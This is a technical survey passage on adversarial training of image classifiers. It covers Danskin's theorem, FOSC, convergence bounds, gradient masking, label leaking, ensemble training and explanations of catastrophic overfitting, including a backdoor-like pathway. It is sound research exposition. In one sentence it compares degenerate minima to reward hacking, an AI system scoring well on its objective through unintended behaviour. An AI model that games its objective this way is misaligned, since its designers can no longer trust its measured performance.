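Exact ties are probably rare in a trained network, but near-ties may be common. Mądry and colleagues found that runs from different starting points ended far apart but at similar losses, and Cevher showed the same pattern in a talk on the work of Robey and colleagues. With a near-tie, Danskin's theorem guarantees improvement only for a small enough step. At θ = 0.01 in the example above, δ = 1 is the only maximiser and its gradient is correct, but a step of 0.1 overshoots to θ = −0.09 and raises the loss from 0.01 to 0.09.

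### Combining the gradients

Latorre and colleagues proposed a remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which uses several maximisers for each update. As *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains, the full set of maximisers may be infinite, so DDi works with a finite number M of adversarial examples. It computes the weight gradient at each example and finds the shortest weighted average of these gradients, using non-negative coefficients that add up to 1. The steepest descent direction is opposite to this average.

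In the example with two weights, the shortest weighted average of the gradients (2, 1) and (−1, 1) is (0, 1), made from a third of the first and two thirds of the second. Moving the weights by 0.1 in the opposite direction lowers both losses to 0.9.

On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that robustness increased faster early in training with DDi than with PGD, and that training was more stable. They saw these gains on networks that used smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs and had no batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values by their mean and spread across the batch. Their theory covers only such networks. Ordinary PGD training still did better on the far more common networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation. Latorre and colleagues reported this as a limitation that current theory cannot explain, and Cevher remarks that in practice the lack of a guaranteed descent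 direction does not seem to matter.

Part of the reason may be that training does not need every step to reduce the loss. If the worst-case loss were convex in the weights, the gradient at any single maximiser would be a subgradient, meaning the slope of a straight line that touches the loss and never rises above it. A small enough step against a subgradient brings the weights closer to the best ones even when it raises the loss, and with suitably shrinking steps the process converges. A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, so this argument is only suggestive. The argument also fails when the attack misses the maximum. In the example with perturbations A and B, the worst-case loss is convex, but A is not a maximiser at θ = 0, and training on it moves the weight away from its best value.

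DDi does not protect against this either. If all M searches return A, any weighted average of their gradients is the same wrong gradient. On the evidence so far, ties are a gap in the theory but a smaller practical concern than perturbations the attack never finds.

### Measuring whether the search has finished

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, introduced a measure of how completely an attack has finished its search, the first-order stationary condition or FOSC. For an original image x₀ and a perturbed image x_k, it is

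$$c(x_k)=\max_{\|x-x_0\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}(x-x_k)\cdot\nabla_xL(\theta,x_k,y)=\varepsilon\|\nabla_xL\|_1-(x_k-x_0)\cdot\nabla_xL,$$

where ‖∇ₓL‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components at x_k. FOSC is the further increase in loss that the attack could obtain inside the box if the loss carried on in a straight line from x_k. It is never negative. It reaches zero when the gradient vanishes, or when every pixel already sits at the edge of its interval towards which its slope points.

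FOSC can detect a search that stopped too early, but it can be zero at a local maximum that is not the worst perturbation. In the example with the hidden unit and logistic loss, FOSC is about 0.24 at the original input and exactly zero at (0.2, 0.5), the harmless corner where PGD stops, even though the model fails at (0.8, 0.5).

Within that limit, FOSC is informative. Wang and colleagues attacked an eight-layer network that they had trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD, and sorted the perturbed test images into 20 groups by FOSC. The lower a group's FOSC, the lower the network's accuracy on it. They also trained networks against PGD with different step sizes. At the end of training, the most robust networks had FOSC values more concentrated near zero. The loss distributions were almost identical across the networks, so they would not have shown which networks were more robust.

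FOSC was also much lower at epoch 10 (an epoch is one pass through the data) than at epochs 60 and 100, so PGD's search converged more easily early in training than later. Wang and colleagues then replaced PGD with single-step FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs. The final network was more robust than one trained with PGD throughout, and PGD's searches late in training converged better. They concluded that an accurate search matters most in the later stages and can be harmful in the early ones. They conjecture that very hard examples interfere with learning basic features if they come too soon.

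They turned this into a method called dynamic training, which sets a FOSC threshold at each epoch and stops running PGD on an image once the image's FOSC falls below it. On CIFAR-10 the threshold fell linearly from 0.5 to zero over the first 100 epochs and stayed at zero for the last 20. The comparison included curriculum training, an earlier method that gradually increases the number of PGD steps. The last column comes from a 30-step attack that uses the Carlini-Wagner loss instead of cross-entropy.

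| Network | Training | Accuracy without attack | Under 20-step PGD | Under Carlini-Wagner loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight layers | PGD | 66.3% | 40.0% | 36.3% |
| Eight layers | Curriculum | 72.4% | 40.1% | 35.8% |
| Eight layers | Dynamic | 72.2% | 42.4% | 37.3% |
| Wide residual | PGD (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| Wide residual | Curriculum | 77.4% | 46.1% | 42.3% |
| Wide residual | Dynamic | 85.0% | 48.7% | 47.3% |

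Dynamic training was the most robust on both networks, but its advantage is smaller than it appears in the PGD column. Measured by the lower of each model's two attacked accuracies, it beat PGD training by 0.9 points on the small network and 1.5 on the wide one. Curriculum training also starts with weak attacks but brought no such gain, so starting with weak attacks is not enough on its own. The learning rate also complicates the interpretation, because Wang and colleagues cut it tenfold at epochs 60 and 100, and the final weights largely reflect the later updates.

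### A convergence bound for an approximate search

Wang and colleagues also proved a bound on how well training can do when the attack stops short. Write ρ(θ) for the robust loss on the training set, and suppose that every search ends with a FOSC of at most τ. With a suitable learning rate, after T updates,

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla\rho(\theta_t)\|^2\;\le\;4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{K\Delta}{T}}+\frac{2M^2\tau}{\mu}.$$

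The left side is the average squared length of the gradient of the robust loss, which is zero when the weights are at a stationary point. On the right, σ measures the noise from training on small batches, Δ is how far the initial robust loss is above its minimum, and K measures how sharply the gradient of ρ can change. M is the largest rate at which the weight gradient changes with the input, and μ measures how strongly the loss curves downwards around its peak.

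The first term shrinks as training continues, but the second does not. If the loss has a single, well-rounded peak inside the box, an attack that stops with a FOSC of τ is within a distance √(τ/μ) of that peak. The error in the weight gradient there is then at most M√(τ/μ). Squaring this gives the second term, up to the factor of 2, so halving τ halves the term. An inaccurate search raises the bound equally at every stage of training, so the bound does not explain why accuracy should matter more towards the end.

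The proof assumes that the loss is strongly concave across the box, so the loss has exactly one maximum there. This rules out ties and missed maxima, the two ways an update went wrong above. The bound therefore describes an attack that was climbing toward the global maximum but stopped before reaching it. But Wang and colleagues themselves describe the inner problem as non-concave in general. The bound also guarantees only that the weights approach a stationary point, where the robust loss may still be high.

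### Convergence relative to the attack

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, proved a result that needs no such assumption about the search. It holds for any attack 𝒜, however poor. Let L_𝒜(θ) be the training loss at the perturbations that 𝒜 finds, and L_*(θ) the true robust loss. For a wide enough network and enough updates, with the weights kept close to their random starting values θ₀, they showed that with high probability

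$$\min_{t\le T}L_{\mathcal A}(\theta_t)\;\le\;\min_{\theta\ \text{near}\ \theta_0}L_*(\theta)+\xi,$$

where ξ is any small tolerance chosen in advance. A smaller ξ requires a wider network and more updates.

The proof treats training as a repeated game. In each round the attack picks perturbed inputs, which define a loss, and the trainer takes one gradient step on it. A very wide network is almost linear in its weights near the starting point, so each round's loss is almost convex. By a standard result on such games, the trainer's average loss is then at most slightly higher than the loss of any one fixed set of nearby weights on the same inputs. The proof takes the most robust nearby weights as this fixed set. Their loss on the attacked inputs cannot exceed their loss on the worst permitted inputs, which gives the right-hand side.

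The right side of the inequality is a true robust loss, but the left side is only the loss under the attack used in training. The theorem allows 𝒜 to leave every image unchanged, in which case it shows only that ordinary training reaches a low ordinary loss. In the example with perturbations A and B, the lowest achievable robust loss is 1.5 and the observed loss starts at 1. The inequality therefore holds from the start, and it continues to hold while training raises the true loss from 2 to 3.

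Gao and colleagues note that their guarantee covers the attack used in training, and that a stronger attack gives a stronger guarantee. In their summary, they make the broader claim that adversarial training finds a robust classifier, which follows only if the attack always finds the worst perturbation.

They also had to show that some robust network exists near the starting point, since otherwise the right side could be large. For this they needed a width that grows exponentially with the number of input values. Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, reduced this to polynomial growth for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. They assumed that the training images lie further apart than twice the largest permitted perturbation, and the required width rises steeply as the distance between images approaches that limit. They also did not have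 to force the weights to stay near their starting values.

This makes the theory's model of networks more realistic, but the guarantee still covers only the loss under 𝒜 on the training images. Neither theorem rules out a network that reaches a low training loss by causing the attack to miss high-loss perturbations.

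## How a model learns to disable a weak attack

In the earlier example with perturbations A and B, the attack returned A whatever the weight was. An attack such as FGSM instead computes its perturbation from the model's gradients, so changing the weights also changes the attack. Training can therefore lower the loss by weakening the attack.

### Two kinds of minimum

Single-step training minimises the average of L(θ, x + δ_FGSM(θ), y), where δ_FGSM(θ) is the perturbation that FGSM computes for weights θ. The weights appear twice, because they also determine the perturbation. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that, for a flexible enough network, this objective has at least two very different kinds of global minimum. At a robust minimum, no permitted perturbation causes a high loss:

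$$L(\theta,x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}},y)\;\approx\;\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\;\approx\;0.$$

At a degenerate minimum, damaging perturbations still exist but FGSM does not find them:

$$L(\theta,x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}},y)\;\ll\;\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y).$$

A model disables a weak attack when its loss is far from linear across the box of allowed perturbations. The training loss is close to zero whether the model is robust or has only disabled the attack, so the objective does not favour the robust model. Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on its formal objective through behaviour its designers did not intend.

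At a degenerate minimum, the attack produces perturbations that are harmless even to other models. If the model had simply overfitted to the attack's perturbations, it would resist them, but they would still be as dangerous as before to other models.

### A cubic example

Suppose that an input has one coordinate, which the attacker can shift by any δ between −1 and 1 (so ε = 1), and that the margin is

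m(δ) = 1 + 0.5δ − 2δ³.

At δ = 0 the slope is 0.5, so the margin falls as δ decreases, and FGSM steps to δ = −1. The tangent at the centre gives a margin of 0.5 there, but the true margin is 2.5, so the perturbed input is much safer than the original. PGD with small steps from the centre does a little better, stalling near δ = −0.29, where the slope reaches zero and the margin is 0.90. Both attacks miss δ = +1, where the margin is −0.5 and the model is wrong.

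PGD reaches this error only if it starts to the right of δ = 0.29, where the slope turns negative. A uniformly random start lands there about 36% of the time. With five random starts, at least one lands there about 89% of the time.

Training this model against FGSM raises its worst-case loss. Training adjusts a and b in the margin 1 + aδ − bδ³, starting from a = 0.5 and b = 2. FGSM returns δ = −1, where the margin is 1 − a + b, so each update lowers a and raises b by the same amount. Both changes reduce the margin 1 + a − b at δ = +1. By the time a reaches zero and b reaches 2.5, the logistic loss under FGSM has fallen from 0.079 to 0.030, while the true worst-case loss, at δ = +1, has risen from 0.97 to 1.70.

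When a drops just below zero, the slope at the centre changes sign and FGSM switches to δ = +1, where it finds the error. The resulting update is about 28 times as large as the previous one, so it pushes a back above zero and returns FGSM to the harmless side. If the steps are small, training settles into a cycle in which FGSM finds the error about once in every 29 steps, and the update that follows disables it again. An exact search would return δ = +1 from the beginning, and the model would become robust once a had risen, and b had fallen, by slightly more than 0.25.

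The trainer treats δ as a constant in each update, so no gradient directly rewards a weaker attack. Training still ends up with a weak attack because a harmless perturbation produces only a tiny update. Tramèr and colleagues make the same point about real networks in an early version of their paper. They note that once the gradients lead to easy perturbations, the adversarial part of the loss has little further influence, and nothing in the objective moves training out of this state.

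### Gradient masking

Gradient masking is the general name for this state. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines it as a mismatch between the local gradient and the direction of the nearest adversarial examples, and lists it among the most common reasons why defences that initially looked effective later fail. The gradient may be tiny or noisy, or it may point the wrong way. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) stresses that defenders can cause this unknowingly.

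Some defences mask gradients by design. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) gives the example of replacing a neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no useful gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reserves the term "obfuscated gradients" for such deliberate constructions. In single-step adversarial training, the masking is in the learned weights rather than in any identifiable component of the network.

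The clearest early evidence is in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016). Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio trained an Inception v3 network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, against a variant of FGSM that takes one step towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. At ε = 16 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, the network's accuracy was 73.9% under this attack and 77.6% on clean images. An iterative version of the same attack reduced accuracy to 1.5%. But iterative perturbations seldom transferred between models, so Kurakin and colleagues concluded that the network had some indirect protection against black-box attackers.

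To test how well the single-step attack still worked on this network, Tramèr and colleagues compared the loss it reached on 1,000 test images with the loss a strong iterative attack reached. On average, the single-step attack reached 19% of the iterative attack's loss on a standard Inception v3 and 7% on the adversarially trained one. (Their appendix makes clear that a lower figure means a weaker attack, although they describe the attack as getting "within" 19% of the optimum.) The true percentages may be lower still, since the iterative attack gives only a lower bound on the maximum loss.

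The average length of the gradient rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so the loss near the images became steeper, and flat gradients do not explain the drop. Instead, the single-step and multi-step perturbations became less aligned. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, fell from 0.13 to 0.02.

The table gives error rates at ε = 16. The transferred attacks use the same single step but compute it on one of four other networks.

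| Attack | Standard Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| Single step, as in training | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random step, then single step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Single step transferred from another network | 35–44% | 35–36% |

On the standard network, the single-step attack caused the most errors when computed on the network itself. On the adversarially trained network, perturbations computed on other networks caused more errors than those computed on the network itself. An attacker with full access should never do worse than one without it, so this reversal is a strong sign of masking. Tramèr and colleagues therefore advised researchers to test every defence with both kinds of attack.

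The masking is local, as the attack with a random first step shows. This attack moves every pixel by half of ε in a random direction, computes the gradient at the new point and uses the other half of ε for a gradient step. It still takes only one gradient computation, yet the error rose from 26.6% to 64.8%. In the cubic example, the same attack first moves to δ = +0.5 or −0.5. From +0.5, the gradient step reaches +1, where the model makes an error, so the attack succeeds half the time, while FGSM never does.

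The randomised attack also beat two gradient steps on the adversarially trained Inception v3, so the gradient at the original image was a worse guide than a random direction. The order was reversed on Inception ResNet v2, where two gradient steps caused an error rate of 41.6% and the randomised attack caused 37.5%.

Transfers in the other direction confirm that the perturbations themselves had become weaker. Single-step perturbations from the standard Inception v3 caused 39.2% errors on an undefended Inception v4, but those from the adversarially trained Inception v3 caused only 31.1%. Training had mostly changed what the attack produced, but it had also made the network somewhat more robust, since perturbations transferred from Inception v4 caused 36.3% errors on the trained network, compared with 43.8% on the standard one.

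The effect was even stronger on MNIST. For two convolutional designs, the ratio of single-step to iterative loss fell from 17% and 25% to about zero. A third design randomly dropped some input pixels during training, and its ratio fell only from 25% to 8%. Without this input dropout, it fell from 23% to 1%. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that dropout varies the perturbations used in training, which makes the attack harder to disable.

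### Label leaking

A network can also lower its training loss by inferring the label from the perturbation, since FGSM uses the correct label to compute it. For a linear two-class model with weights w, FGSM adds −ε sign(w) to every positive example and +ε sign(w) to every negative one. A network that can detect which pattern was added can classify the image correctly without recognising the object.

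Kurakin and colleagues discovered this effect and named it label leaking. They count a label as leaked if the model correctly classifies an adversarial example made using the true label but misclassifies the corresponding example made without it. An Inception v3 trained on FGSM examples was 76.6% accurate on clean images and 88.7% accurate on FGSM images at ε = 8. A competent attack cannot raise accuracy, because the attacker can always leave the image unchanged.

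The network in the ImageNet table never trained on perturbations computed from the true label, so masking does not depend on this shortcut. When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested a network with the least-likely-class attack, accuracy under attack was 72.0% to 73.4%, below the 77.3% on clean images. The effect also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied and harder to recognise. Kurakin and colleagues recommend attacks that do not use the true label. An attacker can, for example, use the model's own prediction instead, so that the perturbation contains no information about the label beyond what the model can compute from the clean image.

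In practice, the two shortcuts are harder to separate. In *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017) found that accuracy on perturbed CIFAR-10 images exceeded clean accuracy even when the perturbations did not use true labels. They compared the gradient at each clean image with the gradient after an FGSM step. For steps between 1 and about 3 on the 0-to-255 scale, the average correlation was slightly negative, so moving further in the original direction reduced the loss. The cubic example behaves the same way. FGSM moves left, the slope reverses at δ = −0.29, and beyond δ = −0.5 the margin is higher than at the clean input, although the perturbation contains no information about the label.

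High accuracy under attack therefore proves that the attack is faulty, but does not by itself prove label leaking. On ImageNet the true label probably explains most of the effect, because accuracy rose 12 points above its clean level when the attack used the label and stayed about 4 points below it when the attack did not. Na and colleagues measured only slightly negative correlations, so a reversed gradient is unlikely to explain such a large jump.

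### When masking appears

Single-step training starts out sound but can degenerate later. Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and compared its loss under FGSM and PGD. After 4,000 updates the two losses were close at ε = 8, so FGSM was still a reasonable substitute for a longer search. By 60,000 updates the loss under PGD was far higher. The network's outputs on single-step and iterative perturbations began to diverge after about 8,000 updates, whereas they stayed close throughout in a network trained with PGD.

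The finished FGSM-trained network also resembled the cubic example in that its loss did not rise steadily as the FGSM step grew, whereas the PGD-trained network's loss did.

It is less clear whether multi-step training can also reach a degenerate minimum. Li, Chen and colleagues argue in *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) that it does on MNIST. Their attack averages gradients over random points near the image to escape places where the loss is flat. It reduced a PGD-trained network's accuracy to 0%, compared with 92.8% under ordinary PGD. But both attacks limited the straight-line distance from the original image, while the network had trained against attacks that limited the change to each pixel. Under the limit used in training, accuracy was 91.3% with the new attack and 92.5% with PGD. The experiment shows severe masking outside the training perturbation set and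 very little inside it. Li and colleagues did not see similar results on CIFAR-10.

### Ensemble adversarial training

If training can weaken an attack that depends on the weights, one remedy is to compute some of the perturbations on models whose weights stay fixed. Tramèr and colleagues called this ensemble adversarial training. For each batch, the trainer randomly picks either the current network or one of several pre-trained networks and computes single-step perturbations on it. The current network then trains on a mix of these perturbed images and clean ones. Perturbations often transfer between networks, so those from a fixed network are a rough substitute for the worst case, and training cannot make them easier. The trainer can also save time by computing them once in advance.

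Tramèr and colleagues attacked the resulting ImageNet networks with perturbations from three networks not used in training. The last column gives the highest error rate under any of 20 such transfer attacks, again at ε = 16.

| Network and training | No attack | Single step on the network itself | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, standard | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, single-step | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
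| Inception v3, ensemble with two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, single-step | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble with two fixed networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Errors under transfer attacks fell by about seven percentage points on each design, while clean accuracy dropped slightly. Masking also decreased. On Inception v3, the single-step attack reached 7% of the iterative attack's loss after ordinary single-step training, 13% after training with two fixed networks, and 18% with three. Adding the third network hardly helped against transfer attacks, which suggests that the main benefit comes from separating the attack from the network being trained rather than from using a variety of networks.

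The method did not protect against an attacker who has the weights. Iterative attacks and the single-step attack with a random start caused about as many errors as they did on the network trained with ordinary single-step training. Perturbations from fixed networks expose the weaknesses that networks share, but an attacker with the weights can look for other weaknesses.

Protection against transfer attacks also proved fragile. The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition, with an average accuracy of 95.3% on deliberately easy images. Tramèr and colleagues derived a bound on the error under future transfer attacks, but it helps only if those attacks are not much stronger than the ones used in training. Later attacks were much stronger, and in a note added in April 2020, they report that the best of these attacks reduced the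 same network's accuracy to 22% at ε = 16.

The choice of fixed networks also matters. Na and colleagues found that networks trained in the same way share weaknesses. A single-step-trained CIFAR-10 network had 55.8% accuracy against iterative perturbations from an undefended network, but 28.5% against those from another single-step-trained network. Their "cascade" training therefore takes iterative perturbations from a network that has already been adversarially trained. This improved robustness to iterative attacks but reduced robustness to single-step ones.

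According to the 2020 note, training against multi-step attacks has since replaced the ensemble method on ImageNet. Multi-step training also protects against transfer attacks. *RobustBlack* (2024) tested 13 black-box attacks on eight ImageNet defences and found that even the most advanced attacks had limited success against simple adversarially trained models. Models optimised to withstand strong white-box attacks also resisted black-box attacks better.

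Another option, which takes less computation, is to keep the single step and randomise its starting point during training. When Tramèr and colleagues tried this on MNIST, the network was over 90% accurate under the randomised attack but only 18.0% accurate under 20-step PGD. In a 2020 note, they report that Wong and colleagues later made a similar method work, with robustness comparable to PGD training, by tuning the step sizes and stopping early. Without such precautions, single-step training can appear to succeed and then quickly collapse to near-zero robust accuracy, which is known as catastrophic overfitting.

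## Catastrophic overfitting in single-step training

Single-step training takes much less computation than multi-step training, but researchers had largely dismissed it as ineffective until Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) revived it in *Fast is better than free* by starting each search at a random point. They also coined the term "catastrophic overfitting" after finding that small changes to the settings could trigger it.

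### A random start

Wong and colleagues draw a starting perturbation η uniformly from the box and take one step from there:

$$\delta=\Pi_S\big(\eta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_xL(\theta,x+\eta,y))\big).$$

They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale and tested it with 50-step PGD and ten restarts. All figures for colour images below use the same pixel scale.

| Training attack | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
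|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image, α = 8 | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.1% | 38.9% | 8 minutes |
| Random start, α = 8 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 minutes |
| Random start, α = 10 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 minutes |
| Random start, α = 16 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 minutes |

The best single-step result slightly exceeds the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had published for seven-step training, which took about 83 hours on the same hardware. Most of the reduction in training time came from half-precision arithmetic and a learning-rate schedule that needs far fewer epochs. Seven-step PGD with the same speed-ups reached 50.7%, more than four points above the best single-step result.

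Wong and colleagues confirmed that the robustness was real at ε = 0.1 by checking small MNIST networks with Tjeng and colleagues' exact verification method. They had trained the networks at ε = 0.3, on pixels from 0 to 1, but verification at that size would have taken too long. At ε = 0.1, the solver proved 96.8% of test images safe after single-step training and 96.7% after PGD training.

Robustness to PGD depends heavily on how the random start is implemented. Over ten runs on MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues' earlier version, which splits ε between the random step and the gradient step, averaged 34.6% accuracy under PGD, with a standard deviation of 36 points. Wong and colleagues' version averaged 86.2%, with a standard deviation of less than one point.

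To catch a collapse, "Fast is better than free" suggests running five-step PGD on one batch of training images after each epoch and stopping training when accuracy under that attack suddenly drops. This saves some robustness, but the table shows that stopping early lowered the plain FGSM network's ordinary accuracy by 14 points.

### How the collapse unfolds

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, retrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at ε = 8. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. Across three runs, the collapse happened between epochs 19 and 21 of 100.

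Pan also saved the weights every 100 batches, or about four times per epoch. Between the last checkpoint before the collapse and the next one, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to zero. Training had reached the degenerate minimum, where the model resists FGSM without being robust.

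Someone who measures accuracy only under the training attack would think the model had improved. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports a similar run in which accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7% as accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero. A short multi-step attack can be just as misleading. After the collapse in Pan's experiment, the model was 86% accurate under three PGD steps of size 2, but ten steps defeated it.

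The cosine similarity between the two attack directions declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell. This warning sign lasts less than one epoch, so logs that record one value per epoch don't show it.

The images also become vulnerable at different times. Among validation images that initially withstood the attack, 16% became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image. These tended to be images the model had classified correctly by a small margin. In a second, independently trained network, the images became vulnerable in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

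### Loss of local linearity

Wong and colleagues first attributed catastrophic overfitting to a lack of variety in the perturbations, because plain FGSM never trains the network on perturbations inside the box. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running ten-step PGD and then pushing every pixel to the edge of its interval. Training on these corner perturbations gave 50.6% accuracy under attack, against 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so using only corners does no harm if they are well chosen.

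They proposed instead that FGSM fails when the loss stops being nearly linear inside the box. A random start helps, on this account, because it shortens the average perturbation, and a linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. For an input with d values, the mean squared length after a random start is

$$d\left(-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}\right).$$

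With α = 1.25ε, this corresponds to a typical change of 0.89ε per pixel, or about 7 when ε = 8. Plain FGSM with a step of 7 and no randomness should therefore work about as well. With early stopping, it reached 45.4%, compared with 45.6% for the random start.

Gradient alignment measures linearity as the average cosine similarity between the input gradients at an image and at a random point in the box around it. Alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch as the network collapsed. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never exceeded the loss under FGSM by more than 5%.

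A network with one convolutional layer and four filters collapsed in the same way because one filter had become an edge detector that amplifies small pixel noise. Random noise therefore switched many ReLUs on or off and changed the gradient. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found no such filter in deep networks.

FGSM stops working because the loss is no longer linear, but this does not explain why training makes the loss so curved. The length of the perturbation cannot be the whole cause either. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) point out in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* that a later method, N-FGSM, avoided the collapse with longer perturbations.

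### Shortcut features

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues looked for the cause in the data. They added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 image, with a different pattern for each class:

$$\tilde{x}=x+\beta\,v(y).$$

Here v(y) is the pattern for class y, with entries of +1 or −1, and β is its strength. They then trained with FGSM at ε = 4 and ε = 6, values at which training on the original images does not collapse.

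When β was much smaller than ε, the network did not use the pattern, and robustness was about the same as before. When β was much larger, the pattern alone was enough for robust classification. When β was close to ε, robust accuracy fell to zero. A pattern of this strength makes ordinary classification easy, but an attacker can cancel most of it, so a robust network must also use the image's original content.

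One experiment, with β = 8 and ε = 6, tested the network on images without patterns and on images with another class's pattern. Before the collapse, at about epoch 8, the network used both the pattern and the image. Afterwards it relied on the pattern alone, much like a network trained without attacks. A PGD-trained network continued to use both. The effect also appeared on other datasets and with a larger network.

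Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues conclude that the collapse is a shortcut, because once the network has made FGSM ineffective, it can use easy features that an effective attack would make unreliable. Their intervention proves that the data can trigger a collapse, but not that training on natural images collapses for the same reason, because nobody has identified the corresponding features in ordinary photographs.

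### A backdoor-like pathway

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model give a particular answer when its input contains a certain pattern. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, argue that a collapsed network has something similar, with one pathway that responds to the image and another that responds to class-specific patterns in the FGSM perturbation. This extends the idea of label leaking, in which a network infers the label from the perturbation.

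A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a random start at ε = 16 collapsed. It was then 80.8% accurate on clean images and 76.6% under FGSM, but 0% under ten-step PGD. When trained with an added loss term that pushes each perturbation away from the average perturbation for its class, the network did not collapse and finished with 34.0% accuracy under ten-step PGD.

This result supports the trigger idea, although the extra term also makes the perturbations more varied, which could help for other reasons. Another of their measurements fits less well, because the perturbations for different classes were easy to tell apart before the collapse but overlapped almost completely afterwards. A class-specific trigger could therefore be only a weak component of them. Gradient masking can also arise without the true label, as it did on ImageNet.

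### Weight drift

Pan explains catastrophic overfitting by the path the weights take during training. He compared the current weights w with their exponential moving average, w̄. After each batch, the average becomes 0.9995 times its previous value plus 0.0005 times the current weights, so it mostly reflects roughly the last five epochs. Under ten-step PGD, the network with averaged weights stayed 44% to 46% accurate, while the accuracy of the network with current weights collapsed.

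Pan then tested networks along the straight line between the average and current weights, recomputing the attack at each point. After the collapse, moving from the average to the current weights removed 69% to 77% of the robustness, but the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level. Pan concludes that the loss barely constrains the weights along this direction, so random variation between batches can move them out of the robust region without training correcting the change.

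The evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. Pan's training used label smoothing, which trains the network to give the correct class a probability of about 0.6 instead of 1. With ten classes, the smoothed loss cannot fall below about 1.5, and a uniform guess gives a loss of 2.3. If the measured loss used the same targets, a 7.5% change would be between a seventh and a fifth of the gap between those two values, which is not negligible.

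The line also starts at the averaged weights, not at the actual weights just before the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion report a jump in FGSM accuracy, which suggests that the loss under the training attack does fall during the collapse. Pan's theory also assumes that the drift has no preferred direction, but he reports that plain FGSM training has a persistent bias that eventually shifts the averaged weights too. This bias suggests that something in training favours the collapsed state.

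### What would separate the explanations

The four accounts explain partly different things. Loss of linearity describes the state in which FGSM fails. Shortcut features and triggers are possible reasons for entering that state, and weight drift is a possible reason why training does not prevent or reverse it. Because each of these three ends with a curved loss, preventing a collapse by keeping the loss linear is not evidence for one of them over the others.

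Several experiments could distinguish them:

- **Noise in training.** If the weights drift at random, larger batches should delay the collapse when the learning rate and number of updates stay the same. If the loss rewards a shortcut, less noise should make little difference. Measuring the loss at the actual weights just before and after the event would also show whether training gains from it.
- **Swapped perturbations.** An experimenter could take an FGSM perturbation from an image of a dog and add it to an image of a ship. If it contains a trigger, a collapsed network should often answer "dog". Curvature alone does not predict this.
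- **Changed data.** If natural shortcut features cause the collapse, weakening them should delay it, just as adding artificial ones brought it forward.

In one relevant test, Pan undid about a fifth of the weight changes since before the collapse, choosing those that carried the most energy. Accuracy under PGD rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% in the healthy network. This is evidence against a pathway confined to a few layers, but not against one spread throughout the network.

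### Keeping gradients aligned

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the FGSM training loss:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_xL(\theta,x,y),\nabla_xL(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\big].$$

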